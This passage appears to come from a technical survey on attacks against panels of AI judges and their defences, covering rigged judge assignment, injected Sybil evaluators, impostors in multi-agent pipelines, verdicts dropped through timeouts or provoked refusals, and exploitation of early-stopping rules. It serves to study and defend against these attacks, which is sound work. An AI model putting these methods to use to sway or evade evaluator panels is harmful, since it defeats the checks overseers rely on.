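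In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used recorded ratings of how hazardous traffic videos looked. Each of 48 people rated 18 of 288 videos, with three ratings per video. The attacker's assignments raised the trained model's average score on new videos by 3.6 points out of 100, or lowered it by 3.5 when that was the aim, compared with assignments that ignored past ratings. When the researchers shuffled which past rating belonged to which video, the gap between the models from the two attacks disappeared. With ratings of chatbot safety, the share of responses that the model flagged as unsafe rose by 5 to 63 percentage points across four setups, but in one the rise could have been due to chance.

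They also analyse how much an attacker who knew every answer could change the results through assignment. With three options, they construct a population of 27 people who prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each by 15 to 12. If each person answers only one of these questions, the attacker can choose nine people for each question so as to reverse any of the three majorities, by 6 to 3. The attacker can even produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The attacker has less control over real populations, and could reach the target in 91 of 120 test problems based on the chatbot ratings.

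In these experiments, the attacker chooses which people rate an item, whereas all nine judges in the three-panel example review the same submission. The experiments are closer to pipelines that choose judges separately for each item. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, decide which judges to call using information about the item, the output of automatic checks, or disagreement among judges who have already answered. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) predicts how reliable each judge will be on the item and selects those with the highest scores. Someone who can tamper with the routing software or its scores can choose who judges each item without altering any judge's verdict.

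### Random and fixed assignments

Random assignment removes this power if nobody can influence the draw. The number of accepts then determines the submission's chances:

| Accepts among nine judges | Single vote | Three panels, attacker assigns | Three panels, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted 21% of the time |
| 5 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted 79% of the time |
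| 6 or more | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Of the 126 ways to place four accepts in nine seats, 27 are 2–2–0 arrangements, which gives the 21%. If each judge accepts with probability 0.4, random assignment reduces the submission's overall chance of acceptance from 52% to 28%, close to the 27% from a single vote of all nine judges.

The pipeline has to keep the original assignment when someone restarts a review. Otherwise, the attacker could repeat the draw until the submission passes, which would take fewer than five draws on average for a submission with four accepts.

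*PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a random draw that others can check. PolyLink is a blockchain-based platform for running language models, where a committee of validators scores the models' output, partly with AI judges. At the start of each period, every validator puts a secret key and data from the blockchain into a verifiable random function. The result determines whether the validator joins the committee, and comes with a proof that the validator computed it correctly. A review pipeline could use the same method to assign judges to panels.

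An operator can also commit to an assignment before the submission arrives. This works only if the assignment is tied to the judges' identities, because an attacker who controls the order of arrival could otherwise still choose the judges' seats. But if the assignment is published, someone writing a submission would know which four judges to win over, two on each of two panels. If the draw happens after the submission is final, winning over four judges gives only a 21% chance of success.

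Fixing part of the assignment also helps. In the video experiment, Liu, Guo and Conitzer assigned half of the rater–video pairs by a public rule that ignored past ratings. This reduced the gap between the upward and downward models from 7.0 points to 2.8, without changing anyone's workload.

Assigning judges at random lowers quality when some judges suit an item better than others. The same is true when academic conferences assign reviewers to papers, and some conferences limit the probability of any particular match so that colluding authors and reviewers can't count on it. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) puts the loss at 5–15% of assignment quality, while *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) reports very little loss in several real deployments. For AI judges, the loss depends on how much they specialise. On one set of comparisons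 between answers, Zhu and colleagues got 73% accuracy by routing each item to about three and a half judges on average, compared with 67% from all seven judges. An operator with specialists like these could draw at random among judges of the same specialty.

If the panels exist only to reduce the number of messages, Krishnamaneni's simpler solution is to have each panel's leader report, instead of the panel's verdict, how many judges voted to accept. The supervisor then adds up the three numbers. The supervisor still receives three messages instead of nine, and the result always matches a single vote among all nine judges, so the attacker gains nothing by moving judges between panels.

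## Injecting evaluators into an AI panel

In the theory, a chair who adds voters picks them from a list of existing people with their own opinions. Someone attacking an AI panel may be able to create the voters. An injected evaluator is a program that the attacker controls and the pipeline counts as a legitimate judge, so the attacker also decides how it votes. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, credits Douceur with introducing this kind of attack in 2002, under the name "Sybil attack". In a Sybil attack, one participant uses false identities to pose as many.

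### Choosing the ballots as well as the voters

An attacker who can choose the ballots avoids the difficulty that made approval voting resistant. In the election built from the numbers 1 to 6, all the voters the chair could add to help w also approved some of its rivals. An attacker with false identities can inject evaluators who approve only w. Each number starts with one approval and w with none, so one injected evaluator produces a seven-way tie and a second makes w win outright. However many candidates there are, the attacker only has to count how many approvals w is behind the leader.

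Under Borda, an injected evaluator has to rank the other candidates too, and with many candidates it can be hard to tell whether even two ballots are enough. An attacker with a few extra identities can avoid this problem. With 20 candidates, for example, two injected evaluators can both rank w first and put the other 19 in opposite orders. Together they give w 38 points and every rival 18, so w gains 20 points on each rival. If w is 50 points behind the leader, three such pairs are enough.

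### The price of a margin

Suppose the honest judges cast a accepts and b rejects, and the attacker wants acceptance. The margin against the attacker is m = b − a. A tie counts as a rejection, so x injected accepts succeed only if a + x > b, which means x must be at least m + 1. If the honest judges cast 3 accepts and 6 rejects, the margin is three and the attacker needs four injected evaluators. An attacker who wants to turn an acceptance into a rejection needs only a − b injected rejects, because a tie is enough.

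The attacker's only computation is a subtraction, but they must also spend money or effort to get m + 1 evaluators onto the panel. If each evaluator requires the same amount, the total grows roughly in proportion to the margin. Computational hardness, where it exists, can make the attacker's work grow much faster.

An attacker whose evaluators vote last can see the margin and use only as many as needed. Otherwise the attacker has to guess how many to inject. If each of nine honest judges accepts with probability 0.4, independently of the others, six injected accepts succeed 93% of the time, and ten always succeed. These figures assume that the honest judges don't read the injected evaluators' reasons, which might change their minds.

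The operator can raise the price by requiring more than a majority for acceptance, but this makes it cheaper to block a good submission:

| Condition for acceptance | Injected accepts needed at 3–6 | Injected rejects needed at 9–0 |
|---|---|---|
| More accepts than rejects | 4 | 9 |
| At least two-thirds accept | 9 | 5 |
| All accept | Impossible | 1 |

### Closed panels and open networks

How hard it is to obtain an identity depends mostly on who controls admission. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or the agents meet in an open environment with no central authority. The more open a system is, the fewer of the necessary controls any single organisation can apply.

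If one company chooses a panel of nine models, it has a list of its judges, so a tenth verdict should stand out. An attacker has to get access to the list or to the software that collects the verdicts, and may then be able to add ten evaluators as easily as one, since most of the effort would go into the break-in. If several companies contribute judges to a shared panel, each can add judges that favour its own products, so their agreement has to limit how many each may contribute. In an open network, anyone can register an evaluator, so an attacker can add evaluators through the normal procedure.

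Open networks often ask only a few evaluators to score each item. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe one such network in *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*. Some computers run language models, and a random sample of others scores each output to determine the payment. Under random sampling, the attacker's influence depends on their share of the whole network. The next table shows how often the attacker's evaluators form a majority of the sample in a large network. If every honest evaluator opposes them, this is also how often they win.

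| Attacker's share of the network | Sample of 3 | Sample of 9 | Sample of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attacker needs about 430 false identities to gain a 30% share of a network with 1,000 honest evaluators, compared with ten to outvote nine honest judges on a panel that counts every vote. But the attacker can reuse the 430 identities on every later item, and if nine evaluators are sampled for each item, about one attempt in ten succeeds.

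Some networks also have a leader, who has more influence than a voter. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes two earlier designs in which the agents vote on one leader's proposal at a time. If they reject a malicious leader's proposal, the network has to start another round, and in Jo's simulation the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of consecutive malicious leaders. A mediocre proposal can also win because the agents never get to choose a better one.

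### Taking over a judge's position

An attacker may not need to add an evaluator to a closed panel, because many pipelines identify an agent only by its position in the workflow and treat whatever process replies from that position as the agent. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied the consequences in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*.

They began with 147 recorded runs of AI agents on two benchmarks, none of them under attack. In 77 of these runs, they found places where an impostor could have replied unnoticed. Retries were a typical case. When a call failed, the system called the same position again without checking that the same process answered.

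They then simulated a pipeline of ten agents, including a planner, two researchers, a reviewer and a final validator, and ran it with GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In one of four attacks, they replaced agents with impostors that returned false results in the correct format. The later agents accepted these results and passed them on in 76–78% of runs, depending on the model, and the pipeline recovered the right answer in at most 22%. The impostors harmed the final answers less than one would expect from these rates, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false material.

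Because the three models differed so little, Bappy and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the pipeline. That is plausible for substitution, since a better model can't check a credential that the pipeline doesn't require. But they tested only one simulated design, and its agents mostly hand work to each other rather than vote. The paper also calls prompt injection the most effective of the four attacks, although that attack had the lowest success rate in its own results, and the 1,080 attack runs it reports fit 30 tasks better than the 20 it describes.

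On a voting panel, an attacker needs fewer impostors if they replace existing judges than if they are added to the panel. Replacing a judge that would have rejected with an impostor that accepts has the same effect as changing the judge's verdict, so two impostors can turn a 3–6 defeat into a 5–4 win. The panel still returns nine verdicts, so an operator who only counts them will not notice the substitution.

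### Why one judge can ruin an average

Many panels average scores instead of counting votes. Suppose four judges score a submission 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and an injected fifth judge reports a score s. The average is then (28 + s)/5. The attacker can raise it from 7 to 7 + B by setting s to 7 + 5B. If nothing limits s, B can be arbitrarily large. A larger panel doesn't prevent this. With N judges, including the injected one, the attacker must report a score NB above the other judges' average to raise the panel's average by B.

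Acharya and colleagues prove a more general version for a judge that fails only some of the time. If one of N judges fails with probability α, and its score is NB/α too high when it does, the panel's average rises by B in expectation. The proof assumes that scores can fall outside the scoring scale. If the pipeline discards anything outside 0 to 10, one judge on a panel of five can change the average by at most two points.

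A median is much harder to move. In the example, the median of the five scores is 7 whatever the fifth judge reports. When judges score several qualities, such as correctness and clarity, each judge's scores form a point in a space with one dimension per quality. The geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance to the judges' points y₁, …, y_N:

‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖

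With only one quality, this is the ordinary median. A program can find it by starting from the mean and repeatedly taking a weighted average in which each judge's weight is one divided by its distance from the current result.

Each judge can be pictured as pulling the result toward its own point. In an average, a judge pulls harder the further away its point is, so extreme scores have extra influence. A geometric median gives every judge an equal pull at any distance, which stops a minority of attackers from dragging the result arbitrarily far. If the result moved far from the honest judges' points, those judges would all pull it back in nearly the same direction, and they outnumber the attackers.

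Statisticians measure this with the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move a result arbitrarily far. For the mean of N scores it is 1/N. For the geometric median it is N/2 rounded up and then divided by N, or about one half. This is the highest breakdown point possible for any rule whose result shifts by the same constant that is added to every score.

A result can still be inaccurate when the breakdown point is high. If a fraction α < 1/2 of the judges is corrupt and the rest are within a distance r of the correct scores, the geometric median is within r(1 − α)/√(1 − 2α) of the correct scores. This bound is 1.15r if a third of the judges are corrupt, but 5r if 49 of 99 are.

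### How much the geometric median helps

RoPoLL, short for "Robust Panel of LLM Judges", is Acharya and colleagues' name for a panel that uses the geometric median. They collected scores from 13 open-weight models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three sets of answers that already had reference scores. They then formed committees of three judges and replaced individual scores at random, at rates from 0 to 50%. This simulates judges that sometimes fail, and no committee gained an extra member.

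The table shows some of their results. The numerical errors are root-mean-square errors on a set of answers with scores from 0 to 4.

| False scores | Geometric median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | Error up to 6.4% higher than the mean's | Usually slightly better |
| 30% replaced by random extremes of the scale | 1.18 | About 1.45 |
| 40% replaced by values far off the scale | 9.2 | 4,951 |

The very large difference in the last row has little practical value. A range check would remove most of those false scores, and results with an error of 9.2 are useless on a scale from 0 to 4. A committee of three can tolerate one false score but not two, and at a rate of 40%, at least two of the three are false 35% of the time. The middle row is more informative because its false scores would pass a range check. The geometric median reduced the error there by 19%. When the false scores were all zeros,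 or mirror images of the correct ones, the geometric median and the mean differed by at most 0.3 on a committee of medium-sized models. The mean was slightly better when the errors were random and favoured neither direction.

The geometric median therefore seems worth using, since it takes little computation and doesn't require an estimate of how many judges are corrupt. It can't improve an accept-or-reject vote, though, because if accept counts as 1 and reject as 0, the median is the same as the majority verdict.

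### Eight honest evaluators and seven malicious ones

Jo developed DecentLLMs and injected evaluators into it. In this system, several worker models answer a question, and evaluators score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system uses the geometric median to combine the evaluators' scores for each answer, then returns the answer with the highest result.

The test used one question, ten answers and eight honest evaluators, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. One answer came from a malicious worker. Jo then added malicious evaluators, who gave this answer full marks and every other answer zero. The system still chose a correct answer from an honest worker with up to six malicious evaluators, but chose the malicious worker's answer with seven.

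Seven malicious evaluators out of 15 were enough, although the breakdown point of a geometric median of 15 points is eight. The breakdown point is the number of points needed to move the result without limit, and an attacker doesn't need to do that on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven were probably enough because they all gave identical scores, so they pulled the median in exactly the same direction with a combined strength of seven. The eight honest evaluators disagreed about the five criteria, so their pulls partly cancelled. If their pulls were on average more than about 29 degrees away from their common direction, their combined strength was less than seven, and the malicious answer would get full marks.

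Jo published every evaluator's total scores, so we can calculate how simpler rules would have done on the same question. The honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points and the malicious answer 181. Each malicious evaluator narrows this 529-point gap by 100, so six are enough for the malicious answer to win under an average. This is the same as the m + 1 calculation, with points instead of votes.

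| Malicious evaluators | Mean of total scores | Geometric median (Jo's test) | Ordinary median of total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Honest answer wins | Honest answer wins | Honest answer wins |
| 6 | Malicious answer wins | Honest answer wins | Honest answer wins |
| 7 | Malicious answer wins | Malicious answer wins | Honest answer wins |
| 8 | Malicious answer wins | Not tested | Malicious answer wins |

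On this question, the attacker had to inject only one more evaluator against the geometric median than against a plain average. The ordinary median did better because total scores have only one dimension, so the honest evaluators' pulls couldn't cancel. One question can't establish which median is better in general. The result also depended on the honest workers giving good answers. With three to six malicious evaluators, some of their answers already ranked below the malicious one.

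### When the attackers reach half

Suppose eight honest evaluators give answer A 90 points and answer B 20, while eight malicious ones do the opposite. If the second group were honest and the first malicious, the scores would be the same, but the right answer would be B instead of A. No rule that uses only the scores can find the right answer in both cases. Attackers who control more than half the evaluators can make the scores look however they want.

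Past this point, a median can do worse than a mean. Tian and colleagues simulated a network with five small scoring models, four of them malicious, and had three of the five score each output. The table shows how much the malicious models changed the average reward paid to the computers that produced the outputs.

| What malicious evaluators did | Mean | Median | Trust-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
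| Added random noise | −1.1% | −0.5% | −1.1% |
| Made occasional large changes | −2.2% | −0.8% | −2.2% |
| Lowered every score | −52.1% | −57.2% | −52.2% |
| Raised every score | +39.3% | +44.9% | +39.4% |

Any three of the five evaluators included at least two malicious ones. When the malicious evaluators pushed scores in the same direction, the median was usually a false score, while the mean still partly reflected the score of an honest evaluator if there was one. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest scores, gave the same results as the median because only the middle of the three scores remained.

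The median was more useful against an honest but inaccurate evaluator. Without any attack, one of the five models tended to give lower scores to better outputs. The median of all five models' scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the quality measure, compared with 0.58 for the mean. That measure was word overlap with a reference answer, which is a crude test of a summary. Tian and colleagues work for DGrid AI, a company that develops such networks. They acknowledge that they didn't study attackers who keep adding identities.

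### Checking identities

If the operator can't tell attackers from honest judges by their scores, they need other information, starting with who runs each evaluator. A judge can sign its verdicts with a cryptographic key, so an outsider can't simply reply in its place. Checking the signature on every call, including retries, would stop the simple kind of substitution that Bappy and colleagues describe.

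But a key proves only that the signer has it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Binding Agent ID* that a key doesn't show who is operating an agent or which program is running. They propose to check the owner's biometric data, record publicly which agents belong to which owner, and require a cryptographic proof that the agent is running its registered program. A panel could then allow each owner one vote, however many agents they have. This would make false identities much harder to create, but an attacker could still recruit other people to register evaluators. A proof that a program is unchanged also doesn't show that it judges fairly.

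### Making evaluators earn their influence

Some open networks give more weight to evaluators with a good record. In the simulation by Tian and colleagues, trust weights did no better than a plain average against any of the four attacks. An evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within five points of the panel's result on a ten-point scale. Almost all evaluators met this standard most of the time, so many weights could rise to the maximum. The method also compares evaluators with a result they helped to produce. If attackers control that result, the honest evaluators appear to deviate.

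Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) combine several defences in *Fortytwo*, a report on their company's own network. A new member must pass tests in its chosen subjects, and its influence then depends on its record. For an attacker with k identities, the cost is roughly

k × (entry tests + running a model in each round + penalties after detection).

This too grows in proportion to the number of identities. Larin and colleagues report that in their simulations, strong enough penalties and a long enough test period make it unprofitable to run more than one identity. But their calculation includes only the rewards the network pays out, and someone who wants a panel to approve harmful code may be willing to lose money on the evaluators. The tests also measure competence rather than honesty, so an attacker who runs a capable model can pass them and build a good record before misusing it.

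To detect collusion, the network tracks how often each member ranks each other member's answers in the top half. By chance this would happen about half the time, and the network reduces the members' influence if the rate is much higher. But a member who regularly gives excellent answers should nearly always be ranked in the top half, so deserved high rankings can look like collusion. False identities that help each other only on a few important items may go undetected. In the company's tests, accuracy stayed above 70% with up to 30% of the members malicious.

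### Counting sources instead of reports

Another approach gives weight to separate pieces of evidence, so that ten evaluators who repeat one source count for little more than one. Bara tested what happens without such a correction. A small language model read invented memos about a company's revenue and estimated the total, and a program combined the estimates into a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, it did so 94% of the time. When the program treated 32 estimates from the same memo as independent, the range was far too narrow and contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Treating 16 estimates as independent worked well when each came from a different memo.

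It is hard to tell which verdicts share a source. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time, "accept" and "reject" are initially equally likely to be correct, and both judges accept. If the judges are independent, the probability that "accept" is correct is about 84%. If the second judge copied the first, the probability is still 70%, but the two verdicts look the same in both cases.

The wording of reports doesn't reliably show which ones share a source. Bara tried grouping reports by the similarity of their explanations. Rewriting the explanations in a different style changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while increasing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by only 0.04. At one threshold, the method merged 62% of pairs from different sources in the same style, and separated 85% of pairs from the same source in different styles. The styles were deliberately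 artificial, and Bara used only one model and one kind of document, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. Asking evaluators to declare their sources wouldn't be reliable either, since an attacker can lie.

All nine judges on a review panel read the same submission, so an operator who counted sources by document would always find just one. The operator would have to group the judges by owner or underlying model instead, and an attacker using false identities would try to disguise both.

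## Dropped votes, missing verdicts and early stopping

A dropped vote may be harder for the operator to notice than an injected judge, which adds an extra verdict. Missing verdicts are so common that many pipelines are set up to continue without them. An attacker who can make a judge fail in an ordinary way may not need access to the pipeline.

### How a verdict goes missing

| Cause | What happens | How an attacker might cause it |
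|---|---|---|
| Time-out | The judge doesn't answer before the deadline | Submit something very long |
| Rate limit | The provider turns away requests for a while | Use up the pipeline's allowance with other submissions |
| Refusal | The model or its provider declines to judge | Include text that sets off a safety filter |
| Unparseable output | The program can't find a verdict in the reply | Include text that makes the judge ramble |
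| Suppression | Someone deletes or blocks the verdict | Tamper with the software that collects verdicts |

In the theory, the chair reads each ballot before deciding whether to delete it. On an AI panel, only an attacker who tampers with the software that collects the votes can do this. The other methods work before the judge has answered, so the attacker has to predict which judges will reject and make only those judges fail. A safety filter that only one provider uses might make this possible.

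Some programs discard unclear verdicts on purpose. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, treats a verdict as invalid if it is ambiguous or contradictory, if the judge copies "A/B/Tie" without choosing, or if the reply is longer than 10,000 characters. In a pilot experiment for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), the parser could not read about 24% of one judge's verdicts but read almost all of another's. In the main experiment, where every reply had to fit a fixed schema, at least 99.8% of each judge's verdicts were valid.

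*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests how much a judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its prompt, records refusals separately from malformed replies. A refusal is not a disagreement, and if refusals counted as verdicts, a judge that refused everything would look perfectly consistent. The benchmark also records when a rewording with the same meaning changes whether a judge answers. An attacker could look for wordings of a submission that make a strict judge refuse.

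Ordinary failures can hide an attack that deletes verdicts, because an operator is unlikely to investigate every review with a missing verdict. Acharya and colleagues measured an average parse-failure rate of 3.4% on one set of answers. If each of nine judges fails independently at that rate, at least one verdict is missing in 27% of reviews.

### How Reasoning Jury carries on

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, describe in unusual detail what their pipeline does when a judge fails. Their system, built at Amazon, uses several language models to find errors in another model's reasoning. The jurors first list errors independently. Then either one model merges the lists, or a moderator leads a debate among the jurors and writes the final verdict. The pipeline has these rules for failures:

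- If some jurors fail at the start, it continues with the others as long as a minimum number remain.
- If a juror fails during the debate, it skips that juror's turn, and it removes the juror after repeated failures in a row.
- If a provider's rate limit blocks a request, it tries again after increasingly long waits.
- It sets a time limit for the first stage, so that one stuck juror can't hold up the rest.
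- If the program that checks a juror's contribution against the reasoning fails, it accepts the contribution.

An error goes into the final verdict if a majority of jurors endorsed it, or if a juror raised it and nobody contested it. The pipeline calculates the majority from the number of jurors that succeeded. Wang and colleagues explain that this stops partial failures from silently changing the voting rule. The rule is still a majority, but the result can change. Suppose two of five jurors endorse a supposed error and three contest it. If two of those three time out, two of the remaining three jurors endorse the error, so it goes into the verdict. If only one juror raised the error and only one contested it, it goes into the verdict when the juror who contested it times out.

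These rules make sense for accidental failures, and the system seems to cope well with losing jurors. When Wang and colleagues reduced their juries to three members, three of the four juries lost at most 1.3 points on a 100-point measure of how accurately they found faulty steps, and the fourth lost 4.0. But each time they removed a juror, they chose the one that had found the fewest errors missed by all the others. An attacker would remove the juror whose vote matters most on a particular item, and the effect of that is hard to judge from average accuracy.

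A three-judge panel is especially vulnerable to missing votes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) left out each member of a panel of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in turn. Each time, the other two disagreed on a meaningful share of items, on which the missing judge had the deciding vote.

### Four ways to treat a missing vote

Suppose the nine judges would vote 4–5, which is a rejection, and an attacker who wants acceptance drops two rejects. Or suppose they would vote 5–4, and an attacker who wants a rejection drops one accept. The result depends on how the pipeline treats the gap:

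| Treatment of a missing verdict | 4–5, two rejects dropped | 5–4, one accept dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | Accepted, 4–3 | Rejected, 4–4 |
| Count it as a reject | Rejected, 4–5 | Rejected, 4–5 |
| Ask a replacement judge | Accepted unless both replacements reject | Accepted if the replacement accepts |
| Require five accepts | Rejected, with four accepts | Rejected, with four accepts |

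Replacing the judge gives the attacker another chance at an accept, even though it seems the fairest treatment. If each replacement accepts with probability 0.4, an attacker who drops one reject from the 4–5 panel gets the submission accepted 40% of the time. If the pipeline ignored the missing verdict instead, dropping one reject would achieve nothing, because 4–4 is a rejection. An attacker who can also drop the replacements' verdicts can keep going until one accepts, which takes 2.5 drops on average. An operator should therefore ask the same judge again before looking for a new one, and limit the number of replacements.

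Under a fixed quota of five accepts, dropping rejects can never cause acceptance, because it doesn't change the number of accepts. In the theory's terms, the rule is immune to constructive control by deleting voters. This is better protection than computational hardness, because the attack fails however much computing power the attacker has. Counting missing verdicts as rejects gives the same result on a panel of nine, because a submission then needs five accepts to outnumber the rejects.

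The quota stops an attacker from getting a submission accepted by dropping rejects, but the attacker can still block a submission by dropping accepts. This takes fewer drops than it would if the pipeline ignored missing verdicts. A submission with seven accepts and two rejects falls below the quota of five accepts after three drops, whereas without the quota the attacker would have to drop five accepts to force a 2–2 tie. An operator should therefore put the quota on the outcome that would do more harm if an attacker caused it. A panel that reviews code for harm should not require five objections to block it, because an attacker could drop objections until the code passes.

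The next table shows the trade-off between false acceptance and denial of service when the judges vote independently and the attacker can drop two verdicts after reading them.

| | Weak submission (each judge accepts with probability 0.4), attacker drops rejects | Strong submission (probability 0.8), attacker drops accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without an attack | 27% | 98% |
| Accepted if the pipeline ignores missing verdicts | 52% | 91% |
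| Accepted if it requires five accepts | 27% | 74% |

Ordinary failures can also block good submissions under a quota. If every judge lost 24% of its verdicts, as the worse judge in the pilot experiment did, the strong submission would pass only 75% of the time even without an attacker. Reliable output formats are part of the defence because an operator whose judges often fail will be tempted to lower the quota.

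A fixed quota also reduces the number of votes an attacker has to inject. If three judges accept and six reject, the attacker needs four injected accepts to win a majority but only two to reach a quota of five. The operator can prevent injection by counting only verdicts from the nine judges on the list.

Some pipelines avoid choosing between the two errors by adding a third outcome. *SLMJury* (2026) studies panels of three small models that mark answers as correct or incorrect. If neither verdict has two votes, the result is "undefined", so dropping votes can turn "correct" into "undefined" but never into "incorrect". *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of matching patients to clinical trials, uses a stricter rule to produce reference labels. At least three of its five judges must find a patient eligible for the patient to be labelled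 eligible, but if even one verdict is missing, the label is undefined whatever the other four are.

For the panel of nine, an equivalent of the *SLMJury* rule would accept a submission with five votes to accept, reject it with five votes to reject, and otherwise send it to a human reviewer. An attacker who drops votes can then waste reviewers' time but can't choose the result. This works only if the reviewers can keep up and nobody sets the software to approve undecided submissions when the queue gets long.

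### Stopping before everyone has voted

Many pipelines leave out votes deliberately to save money. They call judges one after another and stop when the result seems clear.

The most cautious rule stops only when the remaining votes can't change the result. *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls nine different models and checks after each vote whether the leader is far enough ahead. On an accept-or-reject panel of nine, this means stopping as soon as one side has five votes. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) applies the same idea to repeated answers from one model and relates it to curtailment, a much older statistical method. If the leading answer's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, its lead after t votes is about Δt. With a budget of B votes, the result is settled when this lead equals the B − t votes remaining, so the rule saves about Δ/(1 + Δ) of the budget.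 A lead of 40 percentage points saves about 29%.

Other rules save more by accepting some risk. Early-stopping self-consistency, or ESC, stops when the last few answers are identical and returns the most common answer so far. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, combine a run of this kind with a statistical test. After t answers, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two most common answers and σ² the estimated variance of the gap between them. In the experiments with a language model, the test required

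p₁ − p₂ − 2√(σ²/t) ≥ 0.3.

Once the gap passes the test, BARS waits for a run of identical answers long enough to keep the estimated error rate below a target. If the gap doesn't pass in time, BARS checks whether the rest of the budget could settle the question. If it could, BARS uses the whole budget and takes a majority vote. Otherwise, it returns no answer.

Zhu and colleagues use a small set of items with known labels to choose which judges to call before any votes come in. For each judge j not yet on the panel, they estimate G(j), the reduction in squared error from adding that judge, and subtract the judge's cost c(j) multiplied by a weight λ. They add the judge with the highest result if it exceeds a threshold τ, and continue until no remaining judge does. They then repeat the search for particular kinds of item, which may need a specialist.

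| Rule | Stops when | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| EMS | Leader's votes > runner-up's votes + judges not yet called | Called 5.84 of 9 models on average, with the same average accuracy |
| Li and Li | Only one answer can still win | 28–30% of 16 calls, with every result unchanged |
| ESC | The last three answers are identical | 73% of 16 answers on easier mathematics questions and 62% on harder ones, with the same accuracy |
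| BARS | The gap passes the test and a run follows | 22.3% fewer answers than a fixed eight on the easier questions, but no result for 18.8% of them |
| Zhu and colleagues | G(j) − λc(j) ≤ τ for every remaining judge | Called 1 to 3.5 judges on average, from pools of five to seven |

The ESC and BARS figures come from the same test, which used 80 questions of each kind and answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. BARS was right on 93.8% of the easier questions it answered, while a majority vote of all 16 answers was right on 88.8% of all the easier questions. But the majority vote was right on 10 of the 15 that BARS left unanswered. With so few questions in the test, the gain in accuracy could also be due to chance.

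The learned policy sometimes leaves very small panels. Zhu and colleagues found that calling one judge was better than averaging the whole pool for comparing chatbot answers and for rating summaries. That is sensible when every judge is honest, but an attacker who would have needed to control four of seven judges now needs only one, if they can find out which one the pipeline will call.

### How three early votes can decide for nine

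Suppose the panel of nine stops when three counted verdicts in a row agree (a run of three), and otherwise takes a majority at the end. Three of the judges would accept a submission (A) and six would reject it (R), so a full count rejects it 3–6. The table compares this rule with exact stopping, which waits until the remaining votes can't change the result.

| Verdicts in order | Stop after a run of three | Exact stopping |
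|---|---|---|
| A A A R R R R R R | Accepted after 3 judges | Rejected after 8 judges |
| A A R A R R R R R | Rejected after 7 judges | Rejected after 8 judges |
| The same order, with the third verdict dropped | Accepted after 4 judges | Rejected after 8 judges |

An attacker who can put the three accepting judges first gets the submission accepted, because the pipeline stops before calling the six who would have rejected it. An attacker who can't change the order may need to drop only one rejecting verdict, because the pipeline skips the missing verdict and stops after three accepts in a row. If the pipeline counted every verdict, the attacker would have to drop four.

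If the attacker controls the first three judges, the other six can't affect the result. If all nine votes were counted, those three would still need two honest judges to agree with them.

A random order prevents most of this. The run rule accepts the submission in only three of the 84 possible orders of three accepts and six rejects, those where the accepts come consecutively at the start, after one reject or after two. This lowers the attacker's chance of success from certainty to 3.6%. But the pipeline must also count the verdicts in the order it drew. If it calls all the judges at once and counts replies as they arrive, an injected evaluator can go first by answering without reading the submission.

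Calling models in order of past performance can also be risky. EMS starts with the models that have most often agreed with the final result on similar items, so that the panel reaches a decision sooner. Under exact stopping, the order affects only how many models are called. But if a pipeline combined this order with a run rule, an attacker's evaluators could build a good record, move to the front and then decide an item on their own.

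Exact stopping removes the attacks that depend on order, but it can't restore votes that never arrive. It also has to keep counting failed judges as possible votes. Suppose the count is 4–2 for acceptance with three judges to come, so the result is still open. If two of the three time out and the pipeline removes them from the panel, only one vote remains and the submission is certain to pass. An attacker who causes those timeouts is using the deletion guarantee for majority panels. If the pipeline keeps the requirement of five accepts, the submission passes only if the last judge accepts.

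### Guarantees that need random order or honest votes

Exact stopping makes no assumption about honesty, order or independence. Li and Li prove that stopping early gives the same result as using the full budget, even if each answer depends on earlier ones and some calls use up budget without producing a vote. They assume that each call adds at most one vote and that nobody changes earlier votes. Their forecasts of how likely an answer is to win from a given position also assume that future answers are independent draws with the same probabilities.

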